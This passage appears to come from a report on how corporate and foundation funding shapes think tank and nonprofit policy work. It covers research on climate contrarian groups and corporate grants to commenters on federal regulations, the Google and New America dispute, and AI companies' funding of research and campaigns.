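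Natural cycles do not explain recent warming, and the argument that carbon dioxide helps plants is misleading, because faster growth does not cancel the damage from heat and drought. Corporate funding was therefore associated with more attention to some of the weakest claims, a closer link between money and inaccuracy than anyone has shown for nuclear strategy.

Farrell went further and concluded that corporate funding "influences the actual thematic content" of the texts. The journal's press note, reproduced in DeSmog's *Research Confirms ExxonMobil, Koch-funded Climate Denial Echo Chamber Polluted Mainstream Media* (2015), has the weaker phrase "likely influences". Even that is hard to show with his data. His companion article on the same groups, *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (2015), describes the funding measure as a single yes or no for the whole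 period from 1993 to 2013, so a group that received its first cheque in 2010 would count as funded in 1995. He also found that how central a group was in the network had no clear relation to the amount of corporate money it received, but was related to whether it received any. He took this to mean that the donations marked entry into a circle of influence. Donations could do that by signalling approval, without changing what the groups wrote.

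### Five classes of claim

A topic model shows that a text is about carbon dioxide but not what the author claims about it. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, trained a program to recognise particular claims. They collected 255,449 documents published from 1998 to 2020 by 20 prominent conservative think tanks, all but one of them American, and 33 blogs.

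The program learned from paragraphs that people had labelled. Sixty students tried the labelling first but could barely agree with one another, so the team recruited 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths. At least three volunteers labelled each paragraph without knowing who had written it. The trained program then sorted about 4.6 million paragraphs, of which 515,005 contained a contrarian claim. The claims fell into five classes.

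| Class of claim | Example | How far later evidence can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | The climate has not warmed in recent decades | Temperature records refute it |
| Humans are not causing it | Natural cycles explain the warming | Climate research refutes it |
| The impacts are not bad | Carbon dioxide is beneficial | Partly, since impacts vary by place and many are still to come |
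| Solutions won't work | Climate policies harm the economy | Poorly, if the policy never became law |
| Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable | Scientists are alarmist or corrupt | Case by case |

Coan and colleagues recorded the claims in the texts without judging whether they were true. A few of the claims on their list are respectable opinions, such as the view that carbon capture and storage is unproven.

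The think tanks made relatively few claims in the first three classes, which were much more common on the blogs. At first they attacked climate policy about as often as they attacked the science and the people behind it, but after 2008 they consistently made more policy arguments. They therefore put most of their effort into claims that are hard to check against outcomes. For example, the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but never became law, so nobody can compare the predictions of economic damage with what happened.

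In a test, volunteers from a website that fights climate myths found a contrarian claim in half of the paragraphs that contained none. Majority voting and a corrected test set seem to have dealt with most of this problem, because the finished program wrongly flagged only about 5% of such paragraphs. It was weaker on the claim that climate policies are harmful. It missed 45% of the paragraphs that made this claim, and 30% of those it flagged as making it did not.

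### Fourteen think tanks

Coan and colleagues then asked whether a think tank's donors were related to the kind of claims it made. They used the sociologist Robert Brulle's records of grants from 2003 to 2010 and selected the ten donors with the most connections in his network. These included the Koch, Scaife and Bradley foundations, the ExxonMobil Foundation and DonorsTrust, a fund for conservative donors. Because of gaps in the records, the analysis covered only 14 of the 20 think tanks.

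For each think tank, they compared the share of its funding that came from the ten donors with the share of its claims in each class. The slope for attacks on science and scientists was 0.403, so if one think tank got 10 percentage points more of its funding from these donors than another, such attacks made up about 4 percentage points more of its claims on average. The slope was -0.608 for arguments against climate policy (about 6 points less) and 0.205 for the first three classes combined (about 2 points more).

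R-squared measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no fit to 1 for a perfect fit. It was 0.56 for both attacks on science and policy arguments, so differences in donor share could account for 56% of the variation between think tanks in each.

The three results depend on each other because every claim belongs to one of three groups. A think tank that makes proportionally more claims of one kind must make proportionally fewer of the other two combined, so the three slopes add up to exactly zero. The negative slope therefore shows that policy took up a smaller share of the contrarian output of the think tanks that the key donors favoured, but these think tanks didn't necessarily write less about policy.

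The size of the effect is also very uncertain because there are only 14 data points. Judging by the R-squared, the true slope for attacks on science could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.63. Coan and colleagues report a statistically significant result for the first three classes, where R-squared was only 0.25. With 14 points, a result is significant on a standard two-sided test only if R-squared is at least about 0.28, so they may have used a different test.

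The two stronger results are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but 14 points are too few to separate the influence of donors from other differences between think tanks, such as size. Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, found that mid-sized groups, including most of those that work only on climate and energy, devoted 17% of their documents to these subjects, compared with about 8% at the largest groups. A small specialist might attack climate science because that is its niche, and depend on a few conservative foundations because it has few other supporters. A large institute with many economists and many donors would write more about taxes. These differences alone could produce the slopes, even if no donor influenced an analyst.

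### Publishing when Congress votes

In the same documents, claims that climate policy is harmful took up a larger share of the think tanks' output when a bill was announced, and the share rose again before the bill reached the floor for a vote. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House drafted and passed Waxman-Markey, over 40% of the think tanks' claims were of this kind. The program missed many of these paragraphs, so the true share may have been higher. Its errors probably matter less for the timing, since it is unlikely to have made more of them whenever a bill came up.

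The figures are shares of claims, so they show what the think tanks chose to write about in those months, not how much they wrote. The timing does not by itself discredit the think tanks, since legislators need analysis of a bill before they vote on it. Coan and colleagues did not study the bill's supporters, who may well have published on the same schedule. But publishing for a vote means that demand for arguments peaks when there is least time to check them.

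Publicity also affected what think tanks wrote. In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, hackers released emails stolen from climate scientists in what became known as Climategate. The think tanks' accusations against scientists and campaigners peaked in the months around the affair. Coan and colleagues note that media coverage dwindled within days, but such accusations remained common in think tank writing for years, even though several inquiries cleared the scientists of fraud.

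Claims that clean energy won't work followed bills less closely and rose steadily. They reached their highest share in the second quarter of 2020, after years in which the cost of renewable power had fallen sharply. If evidence had been driving the output, one would expect that share to have fallen too, though an analyst can still make a fair case about the cost of storing power or keeping a grid stable.

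### Gifts without a name

At a congressional hearing in 2016, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse held up *Why Scientists Disagree About Climate Change*, a book that the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, had mailed to thousands of schoolteachers. He wanted to know who had paid for it, and nobody could tell him.

A donor can hide such a gift by using a donor-advised fund. The donor gives money to a charity that runs these funds, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the charity on which groups to support. Because the money now legally belongs to the charity, public records name the charity as the giver. If an oil executive puts $1 million into DonorsTrust and recommends a think tank, the records show a grant from DonorsTrust and don't name the executive. Many people use such funds for ordinary reasons. Vanguard Charitable, another of the ten key donors in the study of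 14 think tanks, passes on gifts from clients of all kinds.

Brulle and colleagues tried to trace the funding of 128 American organisations that oppose action on climate change. These groups received $9.77 billion between 2003 and 2018. The researchers could match only $2.65 billion of it to grants from foundations, and 74% of contributions had no identifiable source. DonorsTrust and its sister organisation, Donors Capital Fund, supplied 13.7% of the foundation grants. The original donors of that money are also unknown, which brings the total share with no known original donor to about 78%. By 2018, donor-advised funds of all kinds accounted for 18% of the grants.

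Much of the unidentified money may have innocent sources. It includes small gifts from individuals, and Cato, which was in the study, gets most of its income from individuals. Most of the money also paid for work on other subjects. Brulle and colleagues estimated that about 8% of the funding went to work on climate or energy, based on the share of each group's web documents that dealt with those subjects. Their dollar figures, $36 million a year out of $616 million, give a share closer to 6%.

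The secrecy also weakens the research on influence. In *Testimony Before the Senate Special Committee on the Climate Crisis*, Farrell (2019) said that untraceable funding severely limited what researchers could learn. A group that gets oil money only through DonorsTrust would count as unfunded in his own comparison. Such errors usually make funded and unfunded groups look more alike than they are, so he may have understated the difference between them.

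### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Donors may instead have chosen organisations that already agreed with them. Coan and colleagues describe their results this way, writing that money "tends to flow to organizations that specialize in challenging" climate science. Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* notes that the think tanks and their wealthy donors often share libertarian views, which conflict with giving government more power to limit emissions. Someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to doubt the science behind it even without a grant.

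The donors' habits support this objection. Brulle and colleagues found that the main funders and recipients hardly changed over 16 years. Conservative foundations gave long-term support to build up clearly conservative institutes, while progressive foundations preferred short-term research projects. The conservative foundations' steady support resembles the core funding that James McGann recommended to protect independent research. It may well have protected the institutes from pressure to change their conclusions, but it also let them be wrong about the climate without facing consequences.

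The sudden popularity of the carbon dioxide theme is better evidence of donor influence. If donors had picked groups that already praised carbon dioxide, the theme should have been common among funded groups before 2008. But in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, which gave every opponent of regulation a reason to argue that carbon dioxide was harmless. The funded groups also shared board members and attended the same conferences, so the argument could have spread among them without any donor asking for it.

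Farrell (2019), in *The growth of climate change misinformation in US philanthropy*, looked at the relationship from the donors' side. He searched the event lists and publications of the Philanthropy Roundtable, a right-leaning donor association from which DonorsTrust emerged, for the names of 116 contrarian organisations and people connected to them. Only 46 organisations appeared, of which 42 (91%) had received ExxonMobil or Koch money, compared with 54% of all 116. Richer organisations also appeared more often, but the link with corporate funding remained after he allowed for that. Farrell did not determine who had approached whom, but suggested that both sides had probably sought each other out.

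Better evidence would come from comparing how each institute's claims changed after its first grant with how the claims of similar institutes without grants changed over the same period. If donors simply chose institutes that already shared their views, the funded institutes would have attacked climate science more often than the others before the first grant, and the gap would not widen afterwards. If the money influenced the institutes, the gap would open after the first grant and perhaps narrow when the grants stopped. Larger grants might also produce larger shifts.

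Much of the material already exists. Brulle's records list grants by year, and Coan and colleagues have classified two decades of documents. Coan's team combined these sources only to compare think tanks with one another. Other researchers have since used comments on federal regulations to follow pairs of donors and recipients over time. For climate think tanks, that method could cover only the minority of funding whose source is known.

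## Corporate grants and nonprofit comments on US regulations

American regulators have to invite public comments on most of the rules they propose, and most federal agencies collect them on one website. The comments give researchers a dated record of companies and the nonprofits they fund responding to the same proposals, which the climate studies lacked. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) linked 14 years of these comments to the tax filings of corporate foundations to see whether nonprofits' commenting changes just after a company gives them money. The nonprofits range from churches to research institutes, so the findings apply only partly to think tanks.

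### Matching comments with grants

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may then send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments but need not follow them. When it publishes the final rule, it explains its reasons and how it took the comments into account. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency skips these steps, so officials have good reason to read the comments.

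Officials know that a power company has expert knowledge of what a green energy rule would cost and a motive to exaggerate the cost. If an environmental group with no such motive makes the same point, they may reasonably give it more weight. A grant from the company to the group undermines that reasoning, especially if the officials don't know about the grant.

Bertrand and colleagues started with 1,397 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 lists between 1995 and 2016, 532 of which had a charitable foundation. Foundations must list every grant above $5,000 on their tax returns. The returns give each recipient's name, city and state but not its tax number, so the researchers matched the names to a master list of American nonprofits. They also collected the comments that agencies had posted from 2003 to 2016, and used a program to pick out the 981,232 that seemed to come from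 organisations. The final sample had 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a grant and commented at least once.

For about 10% of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had funded in the same year or the year before commented on the same rule.

### Comparing each pair with itself

That figure alone doesn't show that the grants had any effect. A drug company is likely to give money to health charities, and both are likely to comment on health rules. To account for this selection, Bertrand and colleagues used firm-grantee fixed effects, which compare each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. Suppose a drug company and a patients' charity comment on the same rule in three years out of fourteen, mainly in the years after a grant. Their constant shared interest in medicine can explain why they overlap more than other pairs, but not why the overlap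 is concentrated in those years.

The table shows how much more likely a company and a nonprofit were to comment on at least one of the same rules in a given year if the company had recently given the nonprofit a grant. Across all possible pairs, the average chance of commenting on the same rule was 0.175% a year.

| What the comparison allows for | Rise after a recent grant (percentage points) | Rise as a share of the 0.175% average |
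|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667% |
| The year, and how active each company and each nonprofit is in general | 0.727 | 415% |
| The year, and the usual behaviour of each pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| The usual behaviour of each pair, and how active each company and nonprofit is in each year | 0.080 | 46% |

Nearly nine tenths of the raw difference disappears in the third row. A study that compared funded and unfunded organisations, as most of the climate research did, could therefore find a large gap that the money did little to cause. But the remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

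The 76% in the third row is the study's best-known result, and it is easy to misread. In his own summary of the research, also titled *Hall of Mirrors*, Fisman describes it as a rise relative to years in which the same company and nonprofit had no financial tie. The 0.133 percentage-point increase does come from that comparison, but the 76% is that increase divided by the average for all pairs, most of which never exchanged money. Judging by the first row, pairs with a recent grant commented on the same rule in about 1.3% of years. Without the estimated effect of the grant, that figure would have been about 1.2%, so the rise for those pairs was closer to 11%. In absolute terms, the effect is about one extra year of commenting on the same rule for every 750 pair-years with a recent grant.

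Several checks support a real effect of grants on commenting. In the strictest comparison, grants made the year before a comment were associated with commenting on the same rule, while grants made the year after were not. If a growing common interest explained both the grants and the comments, the later grants should have shown some association too. In an analysis of company-nonprofit pairs with a single grant and no other for at least five years, the chance of commenting on the same rule rose sharply after the grant. The link was much stronger for rules that attracted many comments from nonprofits, where a company has more to gain from allies. However, the 46% estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 86%.

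The method estimates influence only from pairs whose funding changes. If a company gives to the same institute every year and the institute adapts to its wishes, the estimate misses that adaptation because it is part of the pair's usual behaviour. The small effect in the third row therefore doesn't rule out a larger influence from steady support.

Stanford Social Innovation Review, a magazine about nonprofits, reported that a nonprofit is 3 to 5.5 times more likely to comment on a rule when one of its donors has done so, and presented this more dramatic figure as evidence that corporate influence is pervasive. But the figure counts grants from any year between 2003 and 2016, including those made after the comment, so it can't show that the money came first.

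### What the comments contain

Bertrand and colleagues next compared the text of the comments using latent semantic analysis. This technique represents each document by the words it uses, with more weight on rare words, and scores two documents as similar if their patterns match. When a company and a nonprofit it had recently funded commented on the same rule, their comments were more alike than other pairs of comments by 4.7% of a standard deviation. The difference was 6.1% of a standard deviation when the researchers compared the same company and nonprofit with and without a recent grant.

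These effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, 6.1% of a standard deviation would move an average pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The pair-by-pair estimate is only weakly significant. A third test, which compared similar kinds of companies and nonprofits commenting to the same agency, gave an estimate of 3.2%. Removing each organisation's usual writing style from the comparison made the estimates slightly larger.

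Two comments can use similar words and still disagree, so the researchers also scored how negative each comment was, using a list of negative words from business writing. They found no sign that grantees took the opposite view from their donors, but also no sign that a grant brought the tone of their comments closer together. The evidence that grants affect which rules nonprofits comment on is therefore stronger than the evidence that grants affect the positions they take.

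### What the agencies wrote

The third main result is that an agency's discussion of its final rule was more similar to a company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, when a nonprofit the company had recently funded had also commented. Agencies that normally name commenters also cited such companies 33% more often. When the researchers included agencies that rarely name anyone, the citation effects were much smaller and some were no longer statistically significant.

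For this result, Bertrand and colleagues compared companies commenting on the same rule, after adjusting for how much attention each company usually gets. They could not compare each pair with itself, so other explanations are harder to exclude. A company that cares a lot about a rule may write a better comment, send more lobbyists and rally its grantees, and the agency may be responding to the better comment. Adjusting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed the result, which is reassuring, but the lobbying records are crude.

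Fisman goes further in his summary and says that grantees' support matters for the content of final rules. The study did not measure that, because the legal text of a rule is too different from a comment to compare the two in this way. The researchers used only the discussion that accompanies the rule, and an agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it.

### Comments for sale, or comments made possible by money

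Bertrand and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. One, which they call "comments for sale", is that nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. The other, "comments facilitation", is that a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it on a particular rule and gives them the means to comment.

Their case studies mostly support the first reading. In 2014 Florida regulators were considering energy efficiency goals that the utility Florida Power and Light wanted to weaken. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that had received $225,000 from the company, filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The regulators cited those comments when they cut the goals by 90%. The branch's director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. In another case, the American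 Academy of Pediatric Dentistry had called soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay, but after a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation it described the evidence as unclear.

These cases came to light through leaks, lawsuits and reporters looking for scandals, so they show that some nonprofits sell their support, but not how many do. The Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for access to credit in poor and minority communities, may be a more typical case. Bank of America gave it $150,000 in 2010. The next year both objected to a rule that would have made banks keep 5% of the risk on many mortgages. The institute argued that the rule would stop families from buying homes, a natural worry for such a group. In Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, its chief executive said that funders had never influenced its advocacy, and that when banks' comments resemble its recommendations,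 this is a sign that it has persuaded them.

The statistics can't establish which reading is right in general. Comments from the same company and nonprofit were more alike after a grant than at other times, which is consistent with the nonprofit changing its position. But the same pattern would appear if the company gave money only in years when the nonprofit happened to agree with it. Bertrand and colleagues think such precise targeting is less plausible, since the pattern also appeared within narrow sets of issues. Their narrowest test gave the weakest result, though, which limits the force of this argument.

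Corporate grants can mislead regulators even if no nonprofit changes its mind. Suppose five nonprofits support a company's position on a rule and five oppose it, but only two on each side can afford to write a comment. If the company gives grants to the other three supporters, the agency receives five supportive comments and two opposing ones. All seven are sincere, but an official who treats them as a sample of opinion will think that supporters far outnumber opponents. An official who knew about the grants could correct for them and see that opinion was evenly divided.

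This is another case of perspective filtering, with a regulator in place of the minister who samples the literature. It isn't always harmful, because a grant may pay for useful data that the agency would otherwise lack. But it does harm when officials treat the number or variety of supporters as evidence in itself. Lawmakers seem to do this, according to research by Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska. Chicago Booth reports that he studied the positions of 13,000 organisations on 4,700 bills in Congress, and that the variety of interests behind a bill was a better predictor of whether a committee would consider it than lobbying spending or the number of groups involved.

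Fisman argues against banning such grants, because intent is hard to prove and regulators may learn something useful from a company's ability to build a broad coalition. He would rather ensure that regulators know about financial ties between commenters. Companies may resist this. In 2010 an executive at Monsanto, which made the weedkiller Roundup, wrote that the key to a plan to fund outside advocates would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

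### How much corporate charity is political

In an earlier study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), four of the five researchers, including Bertrand and Bombardini, looked at gifts that might please members of Congress. They counted how many of the issues a company lobbied on came before each legislator's committees. When a legislator gained a seat on a relevant committee, the company's foundation tended to give more to charities in that legislator's district. Its political action committee, which makes campaign donations, also gave the legislator more.

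The researchers estimated how much corporate charity is political by comparing how campaign donations and charitable gifts varied with the number of shared issues. A 1% rise in that number went with a 0.637% rise in campaign donations and a 0.040% rise in charitable gifts. They assumed that campaign donations are entirely political, so if charity responds only 6.3% as strongly (0.040 / 0.637), about 6.3% of it is political. American companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political share would be $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what political action committees gave to candidates in the 2013–2014 election cycle.

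The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, and other versions of the calculation gave shares of up to 15.9%. If a committee seat raises the value of a campaign donation twice as much as that of a charitable gift, the share doubles to 12.6%. The researchers also applied a figure from the foundations of very large companies to all corporate giving. The 6.3% covers gifts that may win favour with legislators and does not estimate how much corporate charity buys comments or research.

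### From nonprofits to think tanks

Bertrand and colleagues found that nonprofits focused on research or policy comment more often than others, but that grants do less to prompt their comments. This difference in the effect of grants was marginally significant at best. It is still to be expected, because a think tank usually has past reports that readers can compare with its new ones, while a homeless shelter has no established position on a telecommunications merger. Think tanks may therefore be harder to influence than the average nonprofit in the study, at least in their conclusions. However, the study's firmest result is about which rules an organisation comments on, and money seems to change think tanks' choice of topics more easily than any other part of their work.

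Corporate funders may more often choose research institutes whose work already suits them than change what the institutes say. An internal budget document from the Mobil oil company's foundation listed the benefit Mobil expected from each of its 1994 grants. It recommended $12,500 for the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis and credited the centre with pointing out the safety risks of very strict fuel economy standards. The foundation was paying for more of the work the centre was already doing.

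The study also leaves out much of the money that think tanks receive. The foundations' tax filings don't include executives' personal gifts or gifts that companies make directly. The corporate partnerships that CNAS sells would be missing if companies paid for them directly. The researchers didn't judge whether any comment was accurate, and a grant might allow a think tank to submit a careful analysis that it couldn't otherwise afford.

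Repeating the study on think tanks alone would be difficult, even with perfect disclosure. With 50 think tanks instead of about 11,000 nonprofits, the margin of error would be about 15 times as wide, which is too wide to detect an effect of the size in the third row of the table. A test of AI companies' grants to policy groups would have the same problem.

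## AI and technology companies as funders of policy research

Evidence on technology companies' funding of policy research comes mostly from individual cases, and the most detailed of these predates the current AI boom. In 2017 New America, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, dismissed a prominent critic of Google, one of its largest donors.

### Google and New America

Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, New America's programme on monopolies. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Lynn's team published a 150-word statement praising the decision. Benton's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, which reprints the opening of the New York Times story that broke the news of his ousting, reports that Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million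 since 1999. Schmidt chaired New America until 2016, and its main conference room was called the Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab.

According to Lynn, Schmidt complained to Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive. The statement disappeared from the website and came back a few hours later. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave and gave him two months to turn it into a separate organisation. He took the story to the Times, and New America dismissed him on the day it appeared.

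The two sides disagree mainly about the reason for the expulsion. New America (2017) called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for it "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's repeated refusal to follow its standards of openness and collegiality. Google also denied applying pressure. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After think tank turmoil experts weigh in*, a New America spokesman said that no funder had ever suggested withdrawing money over Open Markets' work. The best argument for this account is that Open Markets had worked at New America for more than ten years, and Google knew its views and had kept giving.

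The emails are harder to reconcile with it. In 2016 Open Markets organised a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren was to speak about corporate concentration. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) reports that Slaughter wrote to Lynn beforehand, "Just THINK how you are imperiling funding for others", explaining that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. New America later released some of Slaughter's emails without Lynn's replies, which The Intercept (2017) obtained. Lynn had answered that the event was public and that his team did not normally warn companies about its work. But even Lynn, the institute's fiercest critic of Google, had made some allowance for its donors. He told Slaughter he had discouraged Warren from giving the speech at New America's own annual conference because it might cause discomfort at a high level.

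The emails show that, a year before the fine, the chief executive judged an event on monopolies by its likely effect on other people's grants, though none contains a threat from Google. The institute's finances help to explain that judgment. Cohen found that companies supplied 12% of revenue in 2016, up from 5% in 2014. On revenue of $38 million, the 2016 share was about $4.6 million. New America had no endowment, and going into 2017 it privately forecast an $11 million fall in its net assets.

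*How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (Bruckner, 2017) quotes at length from an essay in which Slaughter gave her own explanation. Grants paid the researchers' salaries, she wrote, and a donor deserved at least a "heads up" before New America published something the donor would dislike. She said she had never censored anything, and that the statement had been taken down because Lynn's team posted it before she had finished reviewing it. A warning is much milder than a veto, but it lets a donor object before publication, when an objection is most useful.

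New America's board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with the institute. He reported that most of the employees he spoke to were confident of its intellectual independence and did not attribute Lynn's departure to donors. This counts in New America's favour, although people may be guarded with a consultant hired by their employer's board. The Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank* reports that 25 current and former fellows wrote to the board with their concerns.

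The institute then began to disclose how much each donor gave and for what purpose, set up a committee on reputation and risk, and told donors more clearly that it would keep editorial control. It chose not to adopt an official policy on whether staff owe donors advance warning, the question that had caused the dispute. Google is still a donor. New America's *Our Funders* lists Google in its top band for 2026, above $1 million, and also lists Amazon, Apple, Meta and the AI company Anthropic, whose gift was between $10,000 and $24,999.

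Lynn's team continued its research as the independent Open Markets Institute, but New America lost its strongest voice on technology monopolies. Slaughter called that loss by far the worst part of the affair. Whatever her motive for removing the team, legislators who relied on New America would have heard less criticism of Google afterwards.

### What OpenAI has paid for

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now funds think tanks directly. In August, Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that 14 projects would share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and organisations in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. AEI will work with the liberal Urban Institute on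 how AI disrupts the American workforce, while the Progressive Policy Institute will design a system of benefits attached to the person instead of the job.

The cash comes to about $71,000 a project, which is unlikely to make any of the larger institutes dependent on OpenAI. Some exchange of views between rival institutes may also keep the joint project from following a party line. AEI does not publish its donors, so OpenAI's announcement disclosed funding that AEI's website would not.

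The questions a company chooses to fund deserve more attention than the amounts it gives. OpenAI invited proposals on the economic and social effects of AI and on ways to deal with the disruption. This is a sensible subject, but the call largely assumes that AI will spread. An economist with a plan to soften job losses fits it well, while one who thinks governments should slow the technology down would have to look elsewhere for money. The credits have a similar effect, because they give teams a reason to build their methods around OpenAI's models.

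Older technology companies give more. Brookings (2026) lists Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as each giving between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025. Brookings does not let companies or governments give anonymously, so readers of its work on technology can at least look up these donations.

In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million to an international network of scientists studying AI and children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative and inconclusive findings. Promising to publish every result addresses a common fault of company-funded research, that unwelcome results go unpublished. It does not settle who chooses the questions or whether the money continues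 after an unwelcome result.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, was criticised for disclosing late that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning the funding, and acknowledged it on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI had paid for them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

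FrontierMath matters to AI risk analysis because forecasters use scores on benchmarks like it to judge how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's funding did not stop Epoch AI from publishing a result that was awkward for OpenAI. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. The two tests used different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI's figure was false. But readers could weigh the two figures properly only because they knew by then who had paid for the benchmark and who had seen the questions.

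### Campaign money and a hidden sponsor

AI companies and their executives have put far more money into campaigns than into these research grants. The most contentious case is the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, an advocacy group that did no research. It supported a proposed California law requiring AI companies to check users' ages and protect children. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had earlier backed rival ballot measures on the subject. Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January that the two organizations had combined their measures.

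OpenAI's support for the proposal was public, but its role in the coalition was much less obvious. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* summarises a spring 2026 San Francisco Standard report that people who had endorsed the coalition's proposals were surprised to learn that OpenAI was funding the coalition. The coalition's website and its emails to child safety groups did not mention OpenAI, although the Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by the company. One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading". OpenAI, which had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

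In *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*, Wilkins adds that OpenAI's lawyers founded the coalition and that at least two organisations withdrew their support. According to the headline, OpenAI had secretly been funding the groups' work, but in the article Wilkins describes the money going to the coalition, which asked outside groups for their endorsement.

OpenAI's sponsorship was on the public record all along. In a form filed with California's secretary of state in January, OpenAI (2026) gave the name of the coalition's campaign committee, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The filing met a legal duty but did not reach the people deciding whether to lend their names. Those names were valuable because, like a grantee's comment on a regulation, they suggested support from people with no commercial interest. Critics thought the measure favoured the company. EPIC (2026), a privacy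 organisation, joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026) says that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (fake grassroots support). It does not mention the coalition. It also says that OpenAI has made no donations to political candidates or campaigns, which is hard to reconcile with sponsoring a ballot committee unless "campaigns" means only candidates' campaigns.

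In the same statement, OpenAI distances itself from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised it $50 million, and OpenAI described the pledge as a personal matter. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Brockman will not fulfil the pledge after a backlash.

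Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has funded the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded to campaign for AI safeguards, transparency and limits on exports of advanced chips. The group has allied committees that support candidates of both parties. Many people who worry about AI risk share these aims, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in them. Export limits hold back its Chinese competitors, and a large company can usually absorb the cost of new rules more easily than a small one. Anthropic announced the gift itself, so voters could take its interest into account, which was better disclosure than OpenAI's with the coalition. A report by Public First Action would still need as much outside checking as one by Leading the Future.

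| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 policy research projects | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI | $2 million | Research on AI and children | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI | $10 million pledged | Campaign for the California child safety measure | State filing and press reports |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action | Anthropic's announcement |
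| Greg Brockman and his wife | $50 million pledged, not to be fulfilled in full | Leading the Future | The super PAC and press reports |

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for a California AI safety law, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The subpoenas asked who funded the groups, and Encode's also asked for private messages about the law. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was behind the group. Encode said that Musk did not fund it.

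A company facing a lawsuit may legitimately ask whether its opponent is paying its critics. But answering a subpoena is expensive for a group with a handful of staff, and some of the questions went well beyond Musk. A small institute with a critical report on OpenAI now has to consider the legal bill as well as the loss of a possible grant. This can lead to self-censorship even at an organisation that has never taken a company's money.

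### Companies that hold the data

Technology companies also influence research through the people who carry it out. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers, argued that governments should demand a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the 17 had industry positions that the article did not mention. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what they were.

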